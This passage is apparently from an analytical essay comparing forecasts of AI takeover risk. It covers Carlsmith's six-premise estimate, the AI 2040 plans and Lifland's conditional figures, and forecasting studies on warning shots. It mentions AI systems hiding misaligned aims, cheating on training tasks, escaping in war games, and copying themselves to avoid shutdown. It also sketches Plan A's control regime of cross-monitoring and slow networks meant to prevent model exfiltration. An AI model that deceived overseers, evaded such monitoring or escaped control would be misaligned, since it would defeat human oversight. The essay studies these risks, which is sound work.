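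Multiplying the superforecasters' answers to all six questions gives 0.2%, but their direct answer for the whole argument was 1%. These figures can be consistent because the group's answer to each question is a median, and the product of the medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 90% and 20%, a second gives them 20% and 90%, and a third gives both 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, which multiplies to 4%, but the median of their individual products is 18%.

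The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Their apparent confidence that problems will be corrected may therefore partly be an expectation that any catastrophe would come after 2070.

Carlsmith moved his estimates only somewhat towards theirs. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he was unsure how much to trust their record on questions that run for decades. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his. But he accepted that lower numbers from them should reduce his confidence if higher ones would have raised it.

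The superforecasters have since made at least one large error about AI. According to *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This error about the speed of progress is weak evidence about their 5% for premise 5, which is mainly a judgement about what happens after a failure, but it does matter if faster progress leaves people less time to respond.

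### Do multiplied premises give too low an answer?

Multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the exact probability that all of them hold, provided each one correctly assumes the earlier premises. The dispute is about whether people can supply such probabilities. Soares suspected that the format had largely produced Carlsmith's 5%. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will put each premise near 50%, which gives about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Kokotajlo's figures show a related gap, since his premises multiply to about 44% but his overall estimate was 65%.

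Correlation between premises is one way for the product to come out too low. Suppose the world is equally likely to handle AI well or badly. If it handles AI well, premise 4 has a probability of 40% and premise 5 of 10%. If it handles AI badly, they have probabilities of 90% and 70%. The averages are Carlsmith's 65% and 40%, which multiply to 26%. The true chance that both premises hold is

(0.40 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70) / 2 = 33.5%

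A trillion-dollar failure would be evidence that the world handles AI badly, so premise 5 would be about 52%, which would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 6.6%. Carlsmith told Soares he was thinking about revising premise 5 for this kind of reason, since the worlds where AI does a trillion dollars of damage may be the ones where it goes on to take over.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities also leaves out disasters that could happen even if one premise were false. For instance, a system might escape before anyone decides to deploy it. Carlsmith acknowledged that his total was a lower bound, but thought the omitted routes added little. Lifland put the chance of an AI catastrophe by any route about five to ten percentage points above his figure for the six premises.

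Carlsmith's defence was that some claims do require several things to be true. For example, the chance that somebody wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats him is tiny, and stating it as a single claim would hide the reason. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. This is weak support, because he already knew the result from his six-premise version.

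Soares wanted Carlsmith to break down survival in the same way. Survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. If these conditions are given probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, chosen only to illustrate the method, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith objected that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions held. Others made the same objection to his premises, arguing that there may be more than one route to the outcome. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* drew the contrast between risk and survival more directly, observing that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will occur.

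Separate premises still help locate a disagreement. The totals alone don't show that the superforecasters and Carlsmith roughly agreed about the chance of a trillion-dollar failure, or that Thorstad and Aschenbrenner were optimistic for quite different reasons.

### Revisions after 2021

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report raising his estimate to above 10%, without giving new probabilities for the premises. The new total therefore doesn't show whether he had become less confident that a serious failure would be contained. Raising premise 5 from 40% to 80% would bring the total to 10.3% and would mean he had lost much of that confidence. Raising premise 1 to 85% and premise 3 to 60% instead would bring it to 10.1% with no change in that confidence.

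Carlsmith's *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) helps to explain his growing concern. He had long accepted the argument intellectually while instinctively expecting life to go on as normal, and he now gave that instinct less weight. He also set out a rule for judging such changes of mind, under which nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for something will later double. His own had doubled in about a year. The essay gave no new overall probability, and in the superforecaster comparison five months later he said only that he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

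AI progress alone would now change the calculation. A forecaster who treats premises 1 and 2 as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other figures from 2021 gets 9.9%, without changing their views about developers or governments.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* applies a similar method to the events of 2026. It assigns probabilities to 11 reasons why AI might not lead to doom, including a 30% chance that people would identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over. The author had become more optimistic about this over the past year because incidents suggested that dangers would emerge gradually and because companies and officials had reacted to them. Multiplying the probabilities nevertheless gave an estimate of 42%.

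The author then averaged this with the median superforecaster's 0.88%, giving the superforecaster 60% of the weight, and got 17.4%. With the 80% weight the author had used a year earlier, the result would have been about 9%. The average also mixes different outcomes, since the 0.88% is the chance that AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2050.

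## Estimates that change with the plan developers and governments follow

Carlsmith and his reviewers each built an expected mix of company caution, regulation and repair into their premises, and readers have to guess the mix. A forecaster can avoid this by naming a policy and estimating the risk if people follow it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Kokotajlo directs, did this for several policies at once in *AI 2040*, which describes year by year how the United States and China might delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the story a recommendation rather than a prediction.

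Eli Lifland, one of the six authors, also wrote a supplement, *Comparing Possible Plans*, which estimates the risk of takeover under each plan the United States might choose. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports these estimates and how likely five of the authors think each plan is to happen.

### The plans and their odds

In Plan D, AI companies race at nearly full speed while spending at least 1% of their resources on safety. If they spend less, that is Plan E. In Plan C, the leading company gives up part of its lead by slowing down for at least a month to work on safety, and the government does not regulate. Plan C+ adds domestic regulation that slows development by at least two months, and may include chip export controls.

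Under Plan B, which is more aggressive, the United States sabotages China's AI programme to widen its own lead, then uses that lead to work on safety. Lifland scores a version limited to cyberattacks and supply-chain sabotage separately from one that includes physical attacks. Under Plan A, the two countries agree to slow down together, let each other check compliance, and make nearly all their AI research public.

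| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding misaligned takeover | Authors' odds that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2 years (cyber) or 3 years (physical) | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
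| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The two middle columns show Lifland's medians across the ways of carrying out each plan, assuming the attempt begins in early 2029. He measures time from when AI can fully automate coding, a little before it can automate all AI research. The last column shows the range of the five authors' estimates. All five think racing is the most likely course. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, gives it a 50% chance, Kokotajlo and Romeo Dean 30%, Ryan Greenblatt 28% and Lifland 25%.

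Lifland gives Plan A a 72% chance of avoiding takeover but only a 42% chance of leading to a great future. For Plan D, the chance of a great future is 10%. Even if humans keep control of AI systems, a dictator could use those systems to rule everyone else. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

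### Why the estimates differ so much

The authors attribute most of the difference to time and the safety work people can do with it. In their Plan D scenario, AI makes software research five times as fast when it automates coding, and ten thousand times as fast about a year later. Lifland expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. He expects safety work to use 500,000 chip-years of computing power under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A, where a chip-year is one Nvidia H100 AI chip running for a year. Plan A's takeoff is only six times as long as Plan D's, so most of the extra safety work is due to far more being done each year.

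In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July, Kokotajlo explained why a few months would probably not be enough. If a misaligned system hides its aims, developers lack the quick feedback that engineers usually rely on. New designs may also break the safety techniques that worked on old ones. For example, today's models do much of their reasoning in written steps that people can read, but a company in a race could hardly refuse a design that passed unreadable internal signals from step to step if it were five times as efficient. Developers also train models on some coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and finding and removing all of these tasks is not the top priority for companies in a hurry.

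Takeoff length cannot be the whole explanation, however. Plan C's takeoff is only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet its risk of takeover is 60%, compared with 75% for Plan D. Going from C+ to A adds four and a half years and lowers the risk by another 27 percentage points. On Lifland's medians, risk falls far more per week over the first few weeks of delay than over later ones.

Some of this makes sense, because a company can pause at the most dangerous moment and spend much more than 1% of its computing power on safety. (In the Plan C story, companies offer to spend 20%.) But a company willing to give up part of its lead is probably more careful in other ways too, and the estimate for Plan C may include the benefit of that care. A regulator who forced a reckless company to wait five weeks would therefore probably remove less than 15 points of risk.

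The authors call Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan", because they expect safety teams to be too small, too rushed and too optimistic about their own work. They disagree widely about the chance of takeover in the Plan C story. Larsen and Kokotajlo put it at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about 50%, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's 50% is lower than the 60% implied by his own comparison, probably because the story depicts one version of the plan and the comparison covers many.

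Plan B buys more time than Plan C but raises the risk of war. The authors also worry that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown, leaving the world with all the dangers of racing and an early conflict. A 50% chance of avoiding AI takeover does not measure how many people the conflict might kill.

### Verification and the danger of a broken deal

In the scenario, both countries begin in 2029 by declaring their large purchases and sales of AI chips and exchanging inspectors. They stop all new training, while existing models go on serving customers. By the end of the year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power. Research resumes in public in 2030, and AI improves until it matches the best human experts in every field in 2035. The countries then pause again.

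In *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the project, puts the untraceable share of chips at 1.5%. He reports the team's calculation that a country's secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo also responds to people who think a secret project would be much faster. He argues that if it could reach superintelligence in two years on so little computing power, the leading companies could probably do it in a few months with what they have now, so anyone who fears secret projects should fear the present race even more. This is a good argument for preferring Plan A to Plan D, but it would not stop a secret project.

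A deal that collapsed after several years could leave the world worse off, because companies would have built many more chips in the meantime and could race faster. The proposed remedy is to let each country destroy the other's new data centres. Chips could stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The countries could also build in places their rival could seize without starting a world war, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

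The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that the threat would be credible, because a government that destroyed its rival's chips would lose its own in return. By then its economy might depend on them, so it might let the rival cheat. Davidson would restrict the number of chips and allow software to improve, so that a country leaving the deal would have to spend years building data centres. Kokotajlo called this a reasonable alternative but prefers to restrict software, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and because he thinks new kinds of AI are more likely to be misaligned than larger versions of familiar ones.

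### What AI control does in Plan A

According to Alexander, Plan A's safety case for the early 2030s relies on AI control and does not assume that the AI systems are aligned. The systems run in secure data centres with network connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries monitor everything each system does and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams, some using AI, constantly try to defeat the security. Alexander says none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the countries stop AI development at the level of top human experts.

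Kokotajlo thinks control is achievable up to that level because a human expert can still judge whether an action was right. Developers could then study misaligned systems in relative safety, change how they train them and see what happens. He hopes this would produce systems that are honest in every situation people have tested, although nobody could prove they would stay honest in new ones. Vast numbers of these systems would work on a more reliable solution. If they did not find one, the pause could continue.

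The 72% already includes the benefits of control and of the additional years of research. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from each, and the two are hard to separate because researchers can use untrusted AI systems during those years only if control works.

Kokotajlo worries most about human error. Regulators might approve a system that they wrongly believe is safe, and he thinks this is most likely early in the deal, before they have had time to learn. He says that researchers at MIRI expect much the same mistake to happen before anyone has built expert-level systems that are truly trying to help. Publishing the research is meant to reduce this danger, since rival companies would have a strong incentive to point out flaws that a regulator had missed. His second-biggest worry is that the deal collapses.

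### An average over the plans

Lifland's figures are conditional estimates, and combining them with the odds of each plan gives a rough all-things-considered one. The calculation here is not the authors' own. It takes the midpoint of each range in the last column (9, 11.5, 16.5, 15 and 37.5), which add up to 89.5, and rescales them to 100%:

P(takeover) ≈ (9 × 28% + 11.5 × 50% + 16.5 × 55% + 15 × 60% + 37.5 × 75%) / 89.5 ≈ 61%

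If racing were certain, the risk would be 75%, so the possibility that people do something better lowers the estimate by 14 points, to about 61%. Plan A accounts for a third of that reduction, although it has only a 10% probability. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would lower the total by 4.7 points, to about 56%. Moving them to C+ instead would lower it by 2 points, and to C by 1.5. A campaigner who thinks domestic regulation is much easier to achieve than a treaty could reasonably work on regulation first, but would have to shift more than twice as much probability to get the same benefit.

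The 61% estimate of takeover risk is sensitive to how dangerous racing (Plan D) is. The authors' own estimates of takeover risk under Plan D, made under somewhat looser assumptions than Lifland's, range from 45% (Greenblatt) to 90% (Kokotajlo). Using Kokotajlo's Plan D figure in the average and changing nothing else raises the total to 67%, while using Greenblatt's lowers it to 48%. The authors agree much more closely about Plan A, with estimates of takeover risk between 19% and 30%. Shifting ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A therefore lowers the total risk by six to seven points with Kokotajlo's Plan D figure, but by only about two with Greenblatt's.

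The average also combines one author's risk estimates with five authors' odds, and the midpoint of a range may not match what anyone believes. It leaves out an "other" category, which includes a complete halt to frontier development and accounts for the 10.5 percentage points left over by the midpoints. The total would be about 54% if none of those futures ended in takeover and 65% if all of them did.

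The 2029 starting date is a more serious problem. Kokotajlo thinks there is about an even chance that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that happens, governments would be starting these plans after takeoff had begun, and the estimates for the slower plans would be too optimistic.

The plans are also less separate than the average assumes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested starting with domestic regulation and expanding it into an international agreement, so a country could begin in C+ and end up in A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he now wished the scenario had gone that way. He thinks China would take an American proposal more seriously if the United States were already restraining its own companies, and that the restraints would also slow Chinese developers, who borrow heavily from American work. One rule he suggested would require the leading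 companies to use about 80% of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20% for research and training, which now take perhaps half. He guessed that this might slow progress by a quarter or a half. If regulation makes a treaty more likely, moving ten points from D to C+ is worth more than the two points calculated above.

### Kokotajlo's figures from the July interview

The summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview gives more hopeful numbers than Lifland's comparison. The authors put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5–20%, compared with 3–15%, and Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it happens, compared with 28%.

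The wording explains some of the difference. "Something like it" covers looser agreements than Plan A as Lifland defines it, so its probability should be higher. "Total catastrophe" may also be narrower than takeover, which would explain why Kokotajlo's 15% is lower than the 19% that the most optimistic author gives for takeover under Plan A. Kokotajlo may also have had a well-run version of the plan in mind, since he said elsewhere in the interview that people would probably solve alignment "if we do Plan A really well". Lifland's figure is a median that includes clumsy versions.

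Changing Plan A's weight to 12.5 and its risk to 15% lowers the average from 61% to 58%. Even a large disagreement about Plan A changes the overall estimate only slightly, because everyone involved thinks the plan is unlikely.

The 15% is also separate from Kokotajlo's view of where the world is heading. When asked for his overall opinion, he said people are not going to solve these problems in time. He thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on their developers under current conditions.

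His view of how governments behave comes partly from about a hundred war games his team has run, with players acting as governments, companies and AI systems. The standard game starts a few months before AI automates AI research. Leaders quite often change course and agree to shut everything down, typically after an AI has escaped or gone rogue, but by then it is usually too late. In about ten further games, the United States and China had already agreed in principle to something like Plan A, and those games went much better on average.

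A few of them still failed. In roughly two, governments limited how much computing power companies could use for AI development but did not require them to disclose how they used it. Researchers learned little about alignment over the next few years. A new administration then lifted the limits, AI advanced quickly, and misaligned systems took over. Games like these cannot measure the risk of takeover, because in the standard version the person playing the AI decides whether it is misaligned. They are more useful as evidence about timing, and they suggest that the willingness to act may come too late to start Lifland's slower plans.

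### Older estimates of the same kind

The lettered plans began with a post by one of the six authors. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of takeover at 7% under a Plan A with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% under a Plan E with almost no dedicated effort. The letters do not match those in AI 2040 exactly. In the 2025 version, the US government secured a lead of one to three years under Plan B, while under Plan D a small team inside a company worked on safety with little support. Greenblatt's 75% for Plan E is the same as Lifland's figure for racing with at least 1% spent on safety.

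Paul Christiano once put the overall chance of AI takeover at 15%, and at 50% if nobody tried to avoid it. He therefore expected people's efforts to remove 35 points of risk, or 70% of it. In the average over the AI 2040 plans, the chance of something better than racing removes only 19% of the risk. The comparison slightly understates the newer reduction, because Plan D already includes some safety work and Christiano's 50% assumed none. Even so, he thought a world that made no effort was safer than Lifland thinks a race is. Christiano has since become far more worried, as his warning about 2027 shows, so his older estimates are useful mainly as a record of how much a leading researcher once expected ordinary safety work to reduce the risk.

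Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, put the chance of takeover at 10–20% if developers followed a plan of technical safety measures. He set 1% as a goal for a world that developed AI more slowly and with more coordination. Because the 1% is a goal, the gap between the two figures reflects how much safer he thought the world should try to be, and can't be used to forecast what coordination would achieve. Lifland's 28% for Plan A is an attempt to forecast that, and it is above Shlegeris's whole range for technical measures alone.

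### Is Plan A politically possible?

Many readers' first reaction to Plan A was that no government would carry it out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* collects dozens of responses, a large share of them about politics. Kyle Corbitt did not think Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese data centres, especially if China had chosen Canada as a soft target. Yishan, another commentator, argued that China might accept equality with the United States in AI, but not a treaty that kept it in second place. In the scenario, the United States keeps an advantage in computing power. If neither side gives way on this, there may be no agreement that both would sign.

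A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that American politicians do not connect AI with China in the way the scenario requires. The reader thought that if the public became frightened and angry, a candidate could win votes more simply by promising to take over the AI companies.

Kokotajlo accepts that the plan is unlikely, and the authors' estimate of 3–15% reflects that, but he replies that a crisis can very quickly make possible what had seemed impossible. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, became allies after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941. Mowshowitz makes the same point about COVID-19, when governments adopted lockdowns and paid out trillions of dollars within months of such ideas seeming absurd. As for the plan's details, another country could host the data centres if Canada refused, and the two governments could bargain over who gets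 how much computing power.

These precedents show that governments can change course suddenly. They are weaker evidence that governments would choose this particular course. An alliance against an invading army did not require either country to open its most valuable industry to the other. Yishan's objection also still applies despite the offer to bargain, because the two sides might be unable to agree on the share of computing power. But the political objection has a limited effect on the overall estimate. If Plan A had no chance and its weight went to the other plans in proportion, the average would rise from 61% to just under 65%.

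### If superintelligence is not close

A larger disagreement is whether the plan is needed at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the whole scenario implausible and describes a gulf between people who think superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful and those, like him, who do not. The technologist Ramez Naam argues that returns to AI research diminish too steeply for AI to improve itself explosively through software alone. He also thinks the proposed controls on computing and research are likely to lead to authoritarian government, despite the authors' efforts to prevent that.

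Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who expects no superintelligence for decades should oppose Plan A, because the costs would be real and the benefits small. He thinks that premise is wrong, and he notes that Naam compares the plan with an unregulated future in which nothing goes badly wrong. The argument about liberty therefore depends partly on how the technology will develop. Separately, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute has called Plan A's forecast of 50% economic growth in a single year close to science fantasy. Slower growth would shrink the promised benefits but have little effect on the estimates of takeover.

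Those estimates assume that AI will become takeover-capable, so doubts about superintelligence do affect them. A sceptic who gave this only a 20% chance in the period concerned, but accepted Lifland's other figures, would put the risk at 0.20 × 61%, or about 12%. That sceptic could agree with every number in the comparison and still reasonably prefer to wait.

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is unsure which side is right. He proposes that the two camps agree now on a list of alarming events, such as unemployment above 25%, and consider a slowdown if enough of them occur by a certain date. Both could accept because sceptics expect no such events and worriers expect them. Mowshowitz likes the idea but asks who would make the agreement and who would honour it, since people have rushed past many earlier red lines with little thought. For takeover, the list would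 also have to include events closer to a loss of control, as AI could become dangerous well before mass unemployment or without it.

### The case for a complete halt

Nate Soares calls AI 2040 the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts that Plan A would work as written. He expects people who use AI systems to help with alignment to settle on wrong answers and press on when they should stop. He likes that the plan might produce evidence frightening enough to persuade world leaders to switch to a full shutdown, which AI 2040 calls Plan S.

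In the Plan S scenario, almost all the world's AI chips come under supervision, existing models keep running, and research into better algorithms becomes illegal. Progress continues in secret at no more than a tenth of its former speed. The authors say this might be better than Plan A because it is simpler and so harder for well-meaning regulators to get wrong. They still prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to break down within a decade or so, and by then researchers with no new systems to study would have made less progress on alignment. As precedents, Alexander cites the START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades but lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if he became convinced that such agreements could last.

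Lifland's comparison gives no risk for Plan S, but his other figures show roughly how durable a halt would have to be. Suppose a halt carries no risk of takeover while it lasts, but its collapse returns the world to a race with Plan D's 75% risk. The halt is then safer than Plan A, which has a 28% risk, only if its chance of collapse is below about 37%. Soares would dispute the 28%. If he is right that people would probably approve the wrong solution, and Plan A's risk is 60%, the halt is safer if its chance of collapse is below 80%.

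## Forecasts of how far a warning shot would change the odds

In 2022, Eli Lifland estimated the chance that one or more warning shots would turn a future heading for doom into a flourishing one. His estimate starts from the warning shot itself, whereas the AI 2040 comparison starts from a plan that people have already chosen. He says he worked quickly and that the numbers are very rough. Two of his four steps concern people who work on alignment or belong to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research.

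| Step | Lifland's probability | Result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|
| At least one warning shot happens | 75% | 0.9% |
| These communities have a good plan for reacting to it | 50% | 1.3% |
| They have enough influence to get the plan carried out | 35% | 1.9% |
| The plan turns doom into a flourishing future | 5% | 13% |

The product is

0.75 × 0.50 × 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 0.66%

Halving any one factor halves the result, but some factors have more room to rise than others. Making a warning certain would add about 0.2 percentage points, while making the final step certain would multiply the result by twenty. Varying the final step from 1% to 20% would move the result from 0.13% to 2.6%. That is a modest range for what Lifland called a gut-level guess. He chose 5% because he thought AI risk was hard to reduce by any means, though he acknowledged that a warning might make drastic measures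 possible.

The 0.66% applies only to futures in which doom is the default. If those futures have a 30% probability, warning shots lower the overall risk by about 0.2 percentage points. Lifland nevertheless considered 0.66% high for a single influence on such a large problem.

In the earlier worked example, government responses to a warning removed 12% of the risk, about eighteen times Lifland's figure. Most of that gap comes from the example's last step, which assumed that a serious response halves the risk. Lifland also left out responses that need no help from the alignment community, such as a regulator acting on its own or a company frightened by its own model. Someone who expects those responses to matter should put the figure higher than Lifland did.

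His condition also rules out harm, because a future already heading for doom cannot get much worse. A MIRI staff member who allowed for harm was much more pessimistic. Starting from a 1% chance that things go well, this person imagined a large AI disaster in 2023 and gave an 85% chance that it would make no major difference, a 12% chance that it would make matters a lot worse, and a 3% chance that it would make them a lot better. The same person put the chance of any warning shot at 12%, compared with Lifland's 75%, but counted only events at least a tenth as shocking and deadly as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lifland thought a less accurate or less dramatic scare could still be useful.

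### The conditional-trees study

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more systematic attempt in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers looked for events that would be most informative about the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Every interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then named events that would substantially change it. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the most valuable questions.

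The team turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with detailed rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and colleagues who knew the worried experts well ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The team used these results to pick a shortlist, which the superforecasters then answered in full, spending about 20 minutes on each question. Eleven experts each answered a random handful. The average estimated probability of extinction was 17% among the experts and 0.25% among the superforecasters.

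Three of the shortlisted questions described warning shots. Each multiplier below is the average factor by which forecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction would change if the event happened.

| Warning shot | Experts: chance, multiplier | Superforecasters: chance, multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of their savings, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 37%, ×1.9 | 16%, ×13 |
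| By 2030, investigators or developers find that a leading company's AI system behaved deceptively | 66%, ×1.1 | 32%, ×3.2 |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 54%, ×1.4 | 38%, ×2.4 |

All the multipliers are above one, so on average both groups would be more worried after a warning shot. The first event would raise the experts' estimate from 17% to about 32%. The third would raise it to about 24%, while its absence would lower it to about 10%. The second event barely changed the experts' estimate, perhaps because it could be met by a leading company publicly reporting that its own model had behaved deceptively.

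The superforecasters' thirteenfold increase is misleading because it comes from one of the eight, who thought the event very unlikely (0.5%) but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The other seven would not, on average, have changed their estimates. The expert figures come from only five people per warning shot, and the differences in how informative the questions were could easily be chance.

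The wording of the questions also matters. The expert who suggested the first warning shot had specified that people would respond inadequately, but the final question dropped that condition. Another expert suggested a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and others to coordinate closely on alignment. The question writers kept the coordination, in the form of an intergovernmental body, but dropped the disaster. Both experts had said how people would respond, but forecasters who saw the final questions had to guess the response or ignore it.

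One question did include the response to a warning shot, describing a case in which AI systems unintentionally kill more than a million people and experts judge that the global response made no noticeable difference. The superforecasters gave this a 6% chance. It would have multiplied their estimates by 23 on average, though one strong opinion again accounts for much of the increase.

### Evidence of danger and the effect of a response

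A warning shot is evidence that AI is more dangerous than people thought, which raises the estimate of risk. It may also lead people to act, which lowers the estimate. The conditional-trees multipliers combine the two effects, so a multiplier can be above one even if the response is very useful.

A small example with invented numbers separates them. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is hard to control, in which case the risk of takeover is 50% if nobody responds to a warning. Otherwise the risk is zero. The average risk is therefore 10%. A warning shot has a 60% chance of occurring if AI is hard to control and a 15% chance if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the chance that AI is hard to control after a warning is

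(0.20 × 0.60) / (0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.15) = 50%

The warning alone has raised the risk from 10% to 25%. Suppose that people then respond and remove 40% of it, leaving 15%.

| | Probability | Risk if nobody responds | Risk if people respond to a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | 24% | 25% | 15% |
| No warning shot | 76% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Average | | 10% | 7.6% |

A forecaster who expects this response starts with an all-things-considered estimate of 7.6%. After the warning, the estimate roughly doubles to 15%, even though the response has removed ten percentage points of risk. Someone who saw only the doubling might conclude that warning shots are harmful. For the warning to lower the estimate, the response would have to remove more than 79% of the risk, because it must also outweigh the warning's evidence that the risk is higher.

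Lifland's 0.66% estimates only the response effect. The multipliers from the conditional-trees study cannot confirm or refute it, because a forecaster who expects no response and one who expects a good response to a very alarming event could both report a doubling. To tell these two cases apart, researchers would have to ask forecasters for two probabilities, one if the warning happens and people ignore it, and one if it happens and they respond.

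### What would change the minds of concerned and sceptical forecasters

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For eight weeks the participants read, debated online and held video calls across the two groups, looking for events by 2030 that would change their minds (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). They estimated the probability of existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Takeover is a broader event, and one concerned participant lowered their estimate during the study after deciding that takeover without such a catastrophe was more likely.

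The groups hardly converged. The concerned median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptical median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how policymakers and the public reacted after OpenAI released GPT-4. One had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown now seemed more achievable. These people actually changed their estimates because others had begun to respond, although nothing resembling a disaster had happened.

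Each group would learn most from whether people like themselves changed their minds, meaning five alignment researchers for the concerned group and superforecasters for the sceptics. After that, the concerned group would learn most from a declared war between major powers or from tests showing that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics wanted to know whether anyone was likely to develop a technology able to kill everyone, and whether an AI would swing a democratic election on its own initiative.

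The table gives medians for events that bear on warnings and responses, all by 2030.

| Event | Chance: concerned, sceptics | Concerned: risk if it happens, if not | Sceptics: risk if it happens, if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes two deadly disasters, the second worse (ten-minute forecast) | 9%, 0.2% | 37%, 23% | 0.32%, 0.10% |
| AI causes two deadly disasters, the second worse (one-hour forecast) | 5%, 0.25% | 17%, 23% | 1.3%, 0.10% |
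| Tests find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25%, 1% | 25%, 23% | 1.0%, 0.10% |
| Governments enforce a pause in AI research of at least six months | 5%, 3% | 9%, 22% | 0.09%, 0.10% |
| An international AI safety body includes the US and China | 25%, 15% | 17%, 22% | 0.10%, 0.12% |
| The US requires testing before AI systems are deployed | 80%, 10% | 21%, 21% | 0.10%, 0.10% |

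The two versions of the disaster question gave opposite results for the concerned group. In ten-minute forecasts, a pair of disasters raised the median risk to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the disasters lowered the risk to 17%. Perhaps people think first of what a disaster reveals about AI and only later of how governments would react. The institute's researchers have since said that the concerned group expected a lower risk mainly because the disasters would prompt people to act. Differences in wording or in who answered may also have contributed, so this is weak evidence that the response to a disaster would lower risk more than the disaster's evidence about AI would raise it. Even if the result is accurate, a six-point reduction with a 5% chance of happening lowers a forecast made beforehand by only 0.3 points.

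An enforced pause would have a larger effect, cutting the concerned group's median from 22% to 9%. This drop doesn't isolate what the pause itself achieves, though. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants considered everything the event would reveal about the world, as well as its direct effects. A world that agrees to pause may be more sensible in other ways. But governments might pause or regulate AI only because it had become frightening, which would make the measure look less useful than it is.

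Of the study's questions, the one that would most reduce the disagreement was whether tests by the AI evaluation group METR, or a similar organisation, would find dangerous abilities by 2030. Learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents. Most of the expected convergence comes from the case in which testers find no such abilities and the concerned group becomes slightly less worried. A positive finding would also have reassured some concerned participants, since it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities and might prompt a policy response.

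### How much the sceptics rely on a good response

Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists four main sources of disagreement between the sceptical and concerned groups: how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond to dangerous AI. Sceptics tended to think that early signs of harm would produce an effective reaction. One said that AI experts underestimate both how many guardrails there will be and how much good an imperfect guardrail can do. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that by 2100 people will have built powerful AI but not deployed it widely, whether because of coordinated decisions, cost or some other reason, compared with a median of 4% in the concerned group.

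However, trust in society's response cannot by itself explain most of the gap. If the sceptics' 0.12% already assumes that people will prevent nine in ten catastrophes that would otherwise happen, their estimate without that assumption would be 1.2%, still far below 20%. Trust could explain the whole gap only if they expected people to prevent more than 99% of such catastrophes. The sceptics' answers about policy also suggest that trust is not the main explanation. An enforced pause would lower their median only from 0.10% to 0.09%, which makes sense if they think there is little danger this century for a pause to remove.

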